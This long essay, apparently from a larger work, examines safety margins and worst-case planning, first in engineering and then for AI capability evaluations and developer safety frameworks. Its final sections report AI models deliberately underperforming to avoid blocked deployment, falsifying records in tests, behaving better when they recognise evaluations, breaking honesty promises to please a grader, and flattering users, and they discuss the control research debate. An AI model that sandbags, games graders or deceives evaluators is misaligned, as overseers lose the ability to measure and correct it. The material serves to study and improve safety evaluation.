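Finding an option with a guaranteed minimum is harder, because the precaution itself may have an unknown failure mode. Suppose nobody has noticed that heavy rain could collect behind the high wall and flood the plant's pumps. In such rain, the total cost would be $1.2 billion with the high wall, $60 million with the low wall and nothing with no wall. Once somebody points this out, the worst-case costs are $1 billion for no wall, $1.01 billion for the low wall and $1.2 billion for the high wall, so a company that follows maximin must now build no wall. If the chance of such rain is 1 in 10,000, it adds only about $110,000 to the average cost of the high wall, and a company that goes by expected value still builds the low one.

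Designers can be more confident that a precaution will provide a minimum level of protection when it is simple and they have tested it under the conditions they assume. A lift brake that has stopped a full, falling car in a test comes close to meeting this standard. The Glória funicular's emergency brake fell well short of it because nobody had tested the brake.

### Dangerous precautions

The wall that traps rain illustrates the more general objection that every option, including doing nothing, may have a catastrophic worst case. Clarke (2009) raises this objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*. For instance, a 1994 conference on protecting the seas declared that even slight doubt about an activity's safety was enough to stop it if the worst case was serious enough.

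Clarke argues that a rule like this can forbid both an action and its alternative. In an example he takes from the philosopher Neil Manson, deep cuts in American carbon emissions might prevent an environmental disaster, but they might also cause a depression, then chaos, then a dictatorship. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives more ordinary cases. Patients can die while a drug that would have saved them undergoes strict testing, and relocating 270,000 people after the Chernobyl reactor accident caused psychological harm. Clarke thinks people overlook the contradiction because they apply the rule to a proposed action and forget to apply it to the precaution.

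Maximin avoids the contradiction because the planner compares the options' worst cases and picks the less terrible one, even if both are terrible. Clarke accepts that Gardiner's version escapes the paradox in this way, but objects that it fits far fewer cases than supporters of strong precaution want. That limit matters less to a designer deciding whether to fit one brake than to people who hoped for a general rule about new technology.

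The evidence may also be stronger for one disaster than for the other. In *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (2016), the philosopher Gregor Betz describes the argument that "your option might be disastrous too" as weak and preliminary, and expects more careful analysis to replace it. He also notes that Sunstein, though a critic of precaution, defends maximin under weaker conditions than Gardiner's.

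These replies don't help when the worst outcomes are equally bad, as they would be if either choice could kill everyone, because maximin then gives a tie. A refinement called leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but it still ignores probability. A planner using it could accept a 50 percent chance of total disaster over a one-in-a-million chance because the second-worst outcome was slightly better. In that situation, even a rough estimate of the probabilities is better than none.

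### Which possibilities count

The worst case also depends on what the planner can imagine and is willing to take seriously. Hansson has argued that where planners draw the line between possible and impossible affects a decision as much as their choice of decision rule. The sea wall example supports his point, since adding one kind of rainstorm to the list of possibilities changed the high wall from the best choice under maximin to the worst.

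When setting the worst case, a planner could consider only outcomes that someone has shown to be possible, or every outcome that nobody has refuted. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls these approaches modal inductivism and modal falsificationism, and finds a dilemma between them. Modal inductivism omits real dangers, but modal falsificationism may leave no limit to how bad the worst case can be, in which case no design can guarantee a minimum outcome.

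Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, proposes distinguishing several kinds of possibility. Some outcomes are verified possibilities, meaning somebody has shown that they are consistent with present knowledge, though not that they will happen. Others conflict with present knowledge, and planners can set them aside. A third group consists of outcomes that somebody has described but nobody has verified or ruled out.

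The unverified group causes the most trouble. *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (Betz, 2016) gives the example of the United Nations climate panel's 2001 report, which based its range for future sea-level rise entirely on climate models known to leave out a key mechanism, the melting of the polar ice sheets. A larger rise was unverified, but nobody had ruled it out. TEPCO was in a similar position in 2008, when it doubted the assumption behind the 15.7-metre tsunami but had not refuted it.

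Betz's classification suggests that it is reasonable for designers to keep a possibility on the list until somebody shows that it conflicts with what is known. But refutation has limits too. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people worried that it might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group answered that no consistent physical theory allowed such black holes to be both stable and able to draw in matter. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe, but he points out that the group could examine only theories that somebody had already proposed.

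Experts often disagree about where the limit lies. In *What's the worst case?*, the climate scientist Curry (2019) cites a survey that asked 90 experts what level the sea had about a one-in-six chance of exceeding under strong warming. Overall, the answers were close to the climate panel's figure of around one metre, but six experts gave more than 2.5 metres, and the highest answer was over 6 metres.

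Betz admits that his scheme makes the standard decision rules harder to apply. Maximin has no place for an outcome that is only partly established, so the planner must either count it fully or leave it out. *Against possibilist interpretations of climate models* argues that flaws in the models do not justify abandoning probabilities in general, and at most call for comparing the possibilist and probabilistic approaches case by case. That seems right for rainfall or sea level, where there are data to argue about, but it helps less with a failure mode that nobody has described.

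### The uncertainty budget

For designers who find maximin too cautious and expected value too dependent on estimated probabilities, one old compromise is the Hurwicz criterion. It takes a weighted average of each option's best and worst outcomes and ignores everything in between. It works badly for the sea wall. The low wall prevents $400 million of damage in a 5-metre flood, but it costs $10 million more than no wall in both the best case and the worst, so no weighting would favour it.

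A more useful compromise is to limit how many things are assumed to go wrong together. Curry does this informally by calling a worst case "plausible" if it relies on at most one borderline impossible assumption. She warns, however, that counting assumptions can mislead when some barely affect the result.

Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, two operations researchers, gave the idea a precise form in *The Price of Robustness* (2004). The designer states a best estimate and a largest possible error for each uncertain quantity, then chooses a number called the uncertainty budget, written Γ (gamma). The design must survive any case in which up to Γ of the quantities take their worst values together. For a structure that carries several loads, the rule is

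capacity ≥ (sum of the best estimates) + (sum of the Γ largest possible overruns).

The designer doesn't have to predict which loads will be heavier than estimated. Allowing for the largest overruns, up to the budgeted number, covers every other selection of the same size. It also deals with Curry's worry, because quantities that hardly matter are added last. A budget of zero means trusting the best estimates, and a budget equal to the number of quantities means assuming that everything is at its worst.

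Suppose a factory floor has to hold ten machines. Each should weigh 1,000 pounds but could be up to 400 pounds heavier or lighter, and every extra 100 pounds of capacity costs $1,000. To calculate the chance of overload, assume each machine is equally likely to be 400 pounds too heavy or 400 pounds too light, independently of the others.

| Budget (machines at their heaviest) | Capacity in pounds | Extra cost | Chance of overload |
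|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | $0 | 38% |
| 2 | 10,800 | $8,000 | 17% |
| 4 | 11,600 | $16,000 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 12,400 | $24,000 | 1.1% |
| 8 | 13,200 | $32,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 14,000 | $40,000 | 0% |

Each step costs $8,000. The first reduces the chance of overload by about 20 percentage points, and the last by only a tenth of a point. With a budget of six, the floor gives way only if at least nine of the ten machines are heavy, because light machines offset heavy ones.

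The savings grow with the number of quantities. Bertsimas and Sim proved that if the errors are independent and symmetrical, the chance of exceeding the capacity is at most

e^(−Γ² ÷ 2*n*),

where *n* is the number of uncertain quantities. With 100 machines, a budget of 31 is enough to keep the chance below 1 percent. In one of their own examples, a planner packs the most valuable load possible from 200 items, each of which could weigh 10 percent more or less than expected. Full protection against the worst case reduced the value of the load by 5.5 percent. A budget of about 37 kept the chance of exceeding the weight limit below 0.6 percent and reduced the value by only 1.5 percent.

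These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the machines' weights are independent. If there is a 1 in 100 chance that the manufacturer has switched to a heavier steel for all ten machines, the chance of overload with a budget of eight rises from 0.1 percent to about 1.1 percent. Only the full budget of ten covers that case.

The single-failure criterion for reactors resembles a budget of one, except that it counts broken parts instead of heavy machines. The satellite controller would also have passed a check with a budget of one, even though small errors in both gains together made it unstable. A designer who suspects a shared cause, or errors that make each other worse, therefore needs a larger budget than the formula gives. Like a safety factor, the budget doesn't protect against a failure mode left out of the analysis, such as the ten machines vibrating in step and shaking the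 floor apart.

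## Margins and worst-case estimates of what an AI model can do

An engineer can weigh the machines that will stand on a factory floor, but an AI developer who wants to keep a margin or plan for a worst case first has to decide what counts as the load and what counts as the strength.

For an AI model, the load is roughly what somebody could do with the model, such as break into a bank's computers. The strength is the highest capability that the developer's safeguards can handle. Filters and account checks good enough for a model with a student's knowledge of biology might be far too weak for one that could guide a novice through making a weapon. Developers therefore choose a capability threshold, above which a model needs stronger safeguards, and test whether each new model is still below it.

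A test score can be too high, for instance if the model has seen the answers before, or too low, for instance if the testers gave the model poor instructions, no web browser or only one attempt. Developers call the second problem under-elicitation, and a margin is supposed to allow for it.

### A factor of 1.5 on a test score

Suppose a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 50 of 100 hacking problems, and a new model solves 30. Multiplying 30 by a safety factor of 1.5 gives 45, so the model doesn't need them. But the testers could also count failures. The model failed 70 problems, and dividing that by 1.5 gives about 47 failures, or 53 problems solved, so the model does need them. The same safety factor can therefore lead to opposite conclusions, depending on whether the testers apply it to successes or failures.

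The ratio of the threshold to the score also depends on which problems the test includes. If the testers add 100 problems that every model can solve, the new model's score rises to 130 out of 200, or 65 percent, and the threshold rises to 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. The ratio falls from 1.67 to 1.15, although the model hasn't changed. Temperatures in Celsius have the same defect. Twenty degrees isn't twice as hot as ten, because zero is only the point where water freezes. Similarly, what a score of zero means depends on how hard the easiest problems are.

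An additive margin of 20 points gives the same result whether the testers count successes or failures, but the extra problems still shrink the gap between the model and the threshold from 20 points to 10.

Scores can also exceed a safety factor of 1.5 within months. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 27 percent on a hacking exercise in August 2025, and that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent in November. A factor of 1.5 on the August score would have allowed for about 41 percent. These were different models, so a margin for errors in testing the first didn't have to cover the second. But anyone who used the August score to plan November's safeguards would have needed a factor of about 2.8.

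### Compute and time

Training compute, the amount of calculation used to make a model, is a better quantity to multiply. It has a true zero, so a sixfold increase is sixfold in any unit. In September 2023 the AI company Anthropic adopted a buffer of this kind in the first version of its policy on catastrophic risks. The buffer was meant to trigger a warning while a model still needed six times as much "effective compute" to reach the dangerous level. Effective compute also counts better algorithms, so tripling both the amount of calculation and the efficiency of the methods multiplies it by nine.

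Such a buffer lets a developer keep training between tests. If the developer tests again after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a sixfold buffer leaves a factor of 1.5 for errors. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, the whole buffer lasts about ten months. If progress doubles in speed, to an 81-fold increase per year, the buffer lasts about five months.

Compute isn't dangerous in itself, so the developer has to predict what a model with six times as much could do. Suppose, for illustration, that six times the compute always triples a model's odds of solving a problem.

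| Score now | Score with six times the compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 2.7 |
| 30% | 56% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 92% | 1.2 |

The model that solved 30 problems out of 100 would now fail, because 56 percent is above the threshold of 50. A real developer doesn't know that the odds will triple, and Anthropic found that it couldn't make such predictions with confidence. The record of updates that Anthropic keeps with the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that the company's tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic had relied on rough predictions instead. Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step. Anthropic thought the resulting risk was minimal.

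Compute also doesn't measure the improvements people make to a model after its main training, such as giving it better tools. From October 2024, Anthropic's rule was to test a model again after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of such improvements.

A developer could instead measure capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), a report on research priorities, describes a popular benchmark of this type, which tests models on software tasks that take skilled people from seconds to hours. If danger began at eight-hour tasks and a model could manage two-hour ones, the safety factor would be four, whether the testers counted in hours or minutes. If the length a model could manage doubled every four months, that margin would be gone in eight months. The factor has a fixed meaning for task length,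 but task length is an imperfect measure of danger because long tasks aren't always dangerous and some short ones are.

### Buffers without numbers

Anthropic dropped the sixfold buffer and a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on elicitation in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict confidently how large the buffer should be. Anthropic replaced them with general requirements that its testers match the effort expected of potential adversaries and informally estimate how further progress would affect the results.

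The July 2026 version contains no numerical buffer. For each capability threshold, it recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that catastrophic harm will not become significantly more likely. It does mention a factor of 5, but only as part of the definition of a threshold, not as a safety margin below it. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.

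Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" below the critical ones, designed to warn that a model might reach a critical level before Google's next full assessment. Google calls this gap a "safety buffer" and gives no figure for it, as in version 2.0 from its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold.

Google may also move the threshold after a model has reached it, if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable. This can be sensible, since an old test may become too easy to reveal much. But NASA had reasons for each change to its rule on cracked turbine blades too, and an outsider can't easily tell a better estimate from a smaller margin when neither is expressed as a number.

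OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two main thresholds, High and Critical, and the company has acted before it was sure that a model had crossed the higher one. On 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. This monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing as the work it covered. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had also paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold on 18 August. A separate security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had contributed to the slowdown. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed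 that the model met the Critical threshold.

Acting on "cannot rule out" protects against poor testing better than multiplying a score does. If testers do a poor job, the score comes out low, and so does any multiple of it. Under OpenAI's approach, poor testing should leave more possibilities open and lead to more caution. This works only if the people who decide what the tests have ruled out admit when the tests were poor, and a company about to release a product has a reason not to.

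The warning also came late. The confirmation followed the first announcement by only 25 days, and OpenAI had to strengthen the security of its research systems when Astra already existed. The company now says the risks of training and testing models internally grow with their capabilities. A margin that applies only to the release date would not cover those risks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework because models were approaching or reaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023.

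### The European Union's safety margin

European officials have asked for a margin but have not fixed its size. The EU published a code of practice in July 2025, which developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow to help show that they comply with its AI Act. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, ask developers to define measurable tiers of risk and to include a "safety margin" when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. Measure 4.1 says that the margin must take account of three uncertainties:

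- The source of the risk may change, for example because a model improves after the assessment.
- The assessment may be wrong, for example because of under-elicitation, or because similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past.
- The safeguards may fail, for example because somebody circumvents them, turns them off or subverts them.

The first two can raise the load above its estimate, and the last reduces the strength. In the earlier notation, the load grows by a factor of *a*, the strength shrinks by a factor of *b*, and the margin is large enough if *a* × *b* is less than *k*. Suppose a model's capability doubles after the assessment, the testers had underestimated it by a factor of 1.5, and the safeguards are half as effective as expected. The developer would need a safety factor greater than 2 × 1.5 × 2 = 6. A margin set for under-elicitation alone would leave no allowance for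 anything else, much as the toxicologists' factor of 100 came to cover only differences between species and individuals. If somebody turned off a necessary safeguard completely, no finite factor would be enough, as with the broken lift cable.

Measure 4.1 requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", without specifying a number or unit. Before putting a model on the market, each developer must give the EU's AI Office a report that details its margins and describes foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. Officials can therefore question a particular margin, but the developer proposes both the margin and the estimate, whereas banks under the old Basel rule supplied only the estimate.

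A fixed number would have been hard to justify, as Anthropic found with its factor of six. But researchers could check the toxicologists' factor of 100 against real cases such as thalidomide because it was a number, and nobody can do that with a margin described only as "appropriate". The code makes a start by mentioning the accuracy of past assessments, which is similar to how banks backtest their models. Developers could record how far off each estimate was and use those errors to set the next margin.

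*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* supports the idea of a margin because dangerous capabilities may arise unexpectedly. In it, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 percent, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34 percent. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. Anthropic and Google have since revised their frameworks.

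The low marks for unknown risks matter more here than the absence of a number, because a larger margin on a hacking score helps only with hacking. Samwald and colleagues address unknown risks more directly by requiring open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, though these tests can find only behaviour that someone happens to provoke.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Testers can try to make a model as dangerous as possible and measure the result, instead of adding a margin to an ordinary score. This is especially useful for an open-weight model, one whose internal numbers anybody can download. People can retrain such a model, and the developer can't monitor what they do with it or take it back.

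OpenAI used this approach before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) further trained the larger version of the model to bring out its harmful abilities, which they call malicious fine-tuning. They first trained it to stop refusing dangerous requests, which brought refusals close to zero without making it less capable. They then tried to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. They left out a third danger, a model's ability to improve itself, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to a High level in that area and that a little extra training would not get it there.

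The researchers limited their worst case to an attacker who could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. They assumed this attacker had technical expertise, a good training system, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars. To represent the most skilled attackers, they used OpenAI's best training methods.

They compared the result with OpenAI's o3, which the company had judged below the High threshold in both areas, and with three open-weight models from other developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

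| Compared with | Biology | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | One point better on one internal test and worse on the others; about equal on outside tests | Worse on hacking puzzles; both scored zero on simulated networks without hints |
| Open-weight rivals | Generally better, sometimes only slightly | No comparison |

The extra training helped much more in biology than in hacking, partly because the original model had refused many of the biology questions. Even after the training, the model did worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On professional hacking puzzles, any improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Wallace and colleagues noticed that the model often failed because it used its time poorly or stopped too soon, or for other general reasons that more practice at hacking did not fix. They concluded that releasing the model might add a little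 to the biological risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it.

The argument about o3 is that if the retrained gpt-oss is no more dangerous than o3, and o3 is below High, then gpt-oss is below High too. This isn't quite a proof, because gpt-oss scored a point higher than o3 on one test and a model can be dangerous in ways that none of the tests measure. The argument also depends on OpenAI having judged o3 correctly.

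Wallace and colleagues admit that they did not fine-tune the other open-weight models or give them the same tools as gpt-oss, so their comparison underestimates what those models could do at their worst. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that releasing it added little risk. It also means that the risk from models already released was probably higher than the scores suggest.

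A developer can't rely on such comparisons forever. If each of ten releases is only two points better than the last, no single release looks important, but together they add 20 points. Wallace and colleagues make the same point and say that developers must also consider absolute risk. This has become more urgent because in July 2026 Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and several developers of closed models had already reported that they could no longer rule out High biological risk.

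A worst case based on a fixed budget may also stop being severe enough after the model is released, because training will get cheaper and people will still have copies of the model. If the cost of the necessary training fell by two-thirds every year, a $5 million effort would cost about $560,000 after two years.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends that developers treat worst-case tests with adversarial fine-tuning as necessary before releasing an open-weight model. It also recommends considering a range of modified versions, because people will also use versions the developers didn't test. Bengio and colleagues include tests of deliberate retraining for harm among their research priorities.

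### The worst behaviour found so far

Even a determined attempt to make a model dangerous may not reveal the most dangerous thing it could do. Bengio and colleagues write that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a "lower bound" on the worst possible. Most assessments therefore underestimate the worst case. (They call this a conservative bias, although an engineer would normally use "conservative" for an error in the other direction.)

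In April 2025, OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to detect how readily a version of GPT-4o flattered and agreed with people, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. A bigger margin on a biology or hacking score would have made no difference, because the testers had missed a type of harm.

Wallace and colleagues accept that their figures may be too low. Their training data were fairly small and left out some skills, and their tools were simple. Somebody might restore knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. More attempts could also help, and they estimated that the model would need 367 per puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. An attacker working in private might be able to make that many attempts, though doing so on a live system would probably attract attention. If a model deliberately hid its abilities,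 the measured figure could be even further from the true one.

A lower bound on a model's capabilities is enough to show that the model is dangerous. If testers get it to do something unacceptable, better testing won't overturn that result. The objection applies when a developer uses a low score as evidence of safety, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

Statistics can sometimes supply an upper bound on how often a model gives dangerous answers. If 3,000 test conversations contain none, the true rate in similar conversations is probably below 1 in 1,000, because at that rate a clean run would happen only about 5 percent of the time. But a service with a million conversations a day could still produce almost a thousand dangerous answers. The bound also may not hold for attackers, because they don't choose conversations at random.

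A more promising reply is that testers only need to find the worst that a realistic attacker could make a model do, not the worst it could ever do. OpenAI's researchers had better methods than most attackers, so their best result may be close to a temporary upper limit for those attackers. Google reasons this way about AI research. It doesn't expect other groups to try significantly harder than it does, so it can learn from its own progress whether its models are close to the threshold. But for other dangers, Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into bringing out a model's abilities than its own testers do. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which outsiders together found more than 60,000 ways round the safeguards of 19 AI systems.

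When an F-111 survived its proof test, engineers could calculate the largest crack it might still contain. AI testers have no comparable way to calculate how much ability a model could still have after a given amount of effort has failed to bring it out. Bengio and colleagues mention some partial remedies, such as removing a model's refusals, giving it tools or slightly altering its internal numbers, but conclude that established methods can't estimate the worst case with high confidence.

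Developers could at least measure the errors in their past estimates. Suppose outsiders had spent a year working on each of ten older models and never raised a score by more than 15 points above the developer's own result. That would be some evidence for adding 15 points to the next model's score. The evidence would be weaker if somebody invented a new technique, or if the next model worked differently from those ten.

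Finally, a developer can stop relying on the estimate and assume that the model has the dangerous ability. According to Axios, OpenAI said in December 2025 that it was planning as though each new model could reach a High level in cybersecurity. Under-elicitation then matters much less, at least up to that level, because the safeguards are already supposed to be strong enough. But some harmless models will get safeguards they don't need. This approach rarely works for open-weight models, because the people who download them can usually remove the safeguards. A developer who assumes the worst about such a model may have to keep it private.

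## Assuming that an AI model is scheming

A developer who assumes that a model has a dangerous ability must still decide what the model might do with it. The most pessimistic answer is that the model is scheming, or secretly pursuing goals of its own. The argument for planning on that basis has four premises:

- A scheming model can influence what its evaluators see.
- The error in any estimate based on the model's behaviour therefore has no known limit, and no safety factor reliably covers it.
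- Safeguards that hold against a hostile model also hold against a harmless one.
- Developers can limit their estimate of the model's abilities well enough to test those safeguards.

If all of this is true, developers can ask whether their safeguards would work against an untrustworthy model, instead of asking whether the model is trustworthy. But developers learn what a model can do mostly by watching its behaviour, and the argument begins with reasons to distrust that behaviour.

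### Recognising a test

A scheming model can't choose to behave better for its evaluators unless it suspects that they are watching. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. They showed the models records of chats and coding sessions and asked which kind each was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

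A model that scores 0.89 at telling tests from real use still makes many mistakes, but a cautious schemer could work around them by misbehaving only when it is confident that a conversation is real. Suppose its ratings of tests and of real conversations follow two bell curves of equal width. It could then treat 99 percent of tests as tests and still recognise about 28 percent of real conversations as real. Its evaluators would hardly ever see it misbehave, although its users might.

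Li and colleagues asked the models directly, which doesn't show whether a model brings up being tested without a prompt. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the company's o3 model did so increasingly often during one stretch of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader scores the results. The share of alignment-test attempts in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, even though its training tasks included no such tests.

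A model's written remarks about being tested are a poor guide to whether it has noticed a test. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such remarks in 16 percent of its samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43 percent for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol may notice tests less often, or it may mention them less. The same doubt applies to o3. In a test that tempted it to falsify records, o3 misbehaved 95.2 percent of the time late in one stretch of training and 0.7 percent of the time in the released version. The rate at which it wrote about graders and oversight in its reasoning fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write such thoughts down.

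Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn (2025) reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that covert harmful behaviour became more common when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested, and less common when they added it. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Both findings could be right, since a model may act on a suspicion without writing it down.

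The clearest evidence that a scheming model could influence its evaluators comes from tests in which the result can have bad consequences for the model. Schoen and Nitishinskaya describe a quiz in which o3 learned that a high score would block its deployment. The released version of o3 deliberately did badly in about 11 percent of attempts. So a model can sometimes lower its own score, which is enough to support this claim.

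### Pleasing the grader

A model can also mislead its evaluators without any hidden plan, because training has taught it to do whatever gets a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a reward-seeking model acts the same as one that does what its developers intend.

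Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a version of o3 and trained one further on invented documents about a grader that rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI leaders who prefer honesty. They trained the other on documents that swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that forced them to choose between finishing the work and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

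| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Late in training, o3's honesty on this task depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted. Neither version had received safety training, so the figures don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The same trend appeared on average across 14 sets of coding tasks, where the conflict was over minor points of style such as which quotation marks to use, though it was stronger in some sets than in others.

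Reward-seeking differs from scheming because a reward-seeking model may have no goal beyond scoring well on its current task. But evaluators can't tell from a good score whether a model is seeking reward or scheming.

Researchers disagree about how flexible this behaviour is. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes models that pursue reward by adapting to their circumstances from models with habits that were rewarded in training and persist where they are useless. Its author thinks many everyday faults look like habits. Schoen replied that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing Højmark and colleagues. The author already accepted that result but thought the behaviour varied with context, and the exchange ended without agreement on how to settle the question.

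The difference matters for safety factors. A habit should appear in much the same form across tests, so evaluators could measure how much it distorts scores and allow for it. But a model that adapts to its grader may behave differently whenever evaluators change the test, in which case past errors would be a poor guide to future ones.

### What a passed test is worth

Suppose evaluators think there is a 10 percent chance that a model is scheming. A harmless model passes their test only 95 percent of the time because it occasionally makes mistakes. A scheming model passes 20 percent of the time if it doesn't recognise the test and always passes if it does.

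| Chance that a schemer recognises the test | Chance that it passes | Chance of scheming after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 60% | 6.6% |
| 90% | 92% | 9.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 10.5% |

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, warns that passing an evaluation may itself be evidence of deception. The bottom row is an example, but the effect is tiny and arises only when scheming models pass more often than harmless ones. More often, evaluators learn almost nothing from a pass.

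A safety factor can't correct for a model that behaves well only because it is being tested. If a model does nothing harmful in a thousand tests, its measured rate of harm is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The tests do give a statistical upper limit on the rate, but the limit holds only if the model behaves the same way in real use. Banks also had a reason to make their risks look small, but supervisors could compare their reports with their later losses. A developer might be unable to make that comparison until a scheming model had already done serious damage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that at least one outside evaluator has declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

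The case against estimates is weaker for a model's abilities than for its intentions. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) discuss two ways to stop a model from understating what it can do. Developers can train it on good solutions to tasks almost identical to those in the test. A model that does well on the training tasks will have trouble pretending that it can't do the test tasks. Developers can also test a series of increasingly powerful models, whose scores should rise, and investigate any unexpected dip.

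Both methods could fail, because the example solutions may be worse than the model's own best work, and some abilities appear suddenly instead of growing smoothly. Still, they give developers some idea of how large the error could be, as OpenAI's deliberate retraining of gpt-oss did. Neither method works for a model's intentions, because nobody has known correct answers to check the results against.

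### Hostile models and careless ones

The claim that safeguards against a hostile model also work against a harmless one follows the cryptographer's reasoning in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, where a solution to the pessimistic problem also solves easier ones. The claim holds for safeguards that block an action whatever the reason for it. Denying a coding agent permission to delete a company's backups protects them from both a hostile agent and one that has misread its instructions.

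Safeguards that depend on spotting bad intent, however, can miss accidents. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it hid its actions as well as the most skilled humans do. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, responded with two accidents in which nobody hid anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after it installed bad code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes.

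The first loss is well above the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, though the second is below it. A monitor that looks for deception might have approved either change. A rule that staff must try every update on a few machines first would apply to malicious and careless updates alike.

A careless model may also cause problems more often than a scheming one. A schemer has reason to act rarely, so two reviewers who can each investigate five alarms a day might be enough to catch it, but a careless model could set off 300 alarms a day and overwhelm them. Similarly, the reactor at Three Mile Island was designed for a huge pipe break but melted down after a small leak. Developers therefore need to check, for each safeguard separately, whether scheming is the worst case.

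### Plausible but wrong research

Dominance is hardest to defend when the model's job is safety research. Some developers hope to use early powerful models to work out how to make much more powerful ones safe. Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, thinks the main danger in that plan is "slop", meaning work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. Nobody can safely test a method for aligning a superintelligence by building one. A laboratory could therefore adopt a bad method and lose control of the superintelligence it builds, even if the model that did the research never schemed. Wentworth considers 2 to 20 percent a sensible range for the chance that an early model schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the risk lies elsewhere.

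Shlegeris, a leading advocate of planning for scheming models, called this a reasonable account of the approach's limitations, but he didn't think it justified giving the approach less than about 20 percent of safety research. Preventing early models from escaping or sabotaging research seemed useful to him on almost any view. He also counts getting useful research out of scheming models as part of the same work. Eight months later, Wentworth wrote that neither of them had argued their real disagreement, about how likely early models are to scheme and how hard scheming would be to fix.

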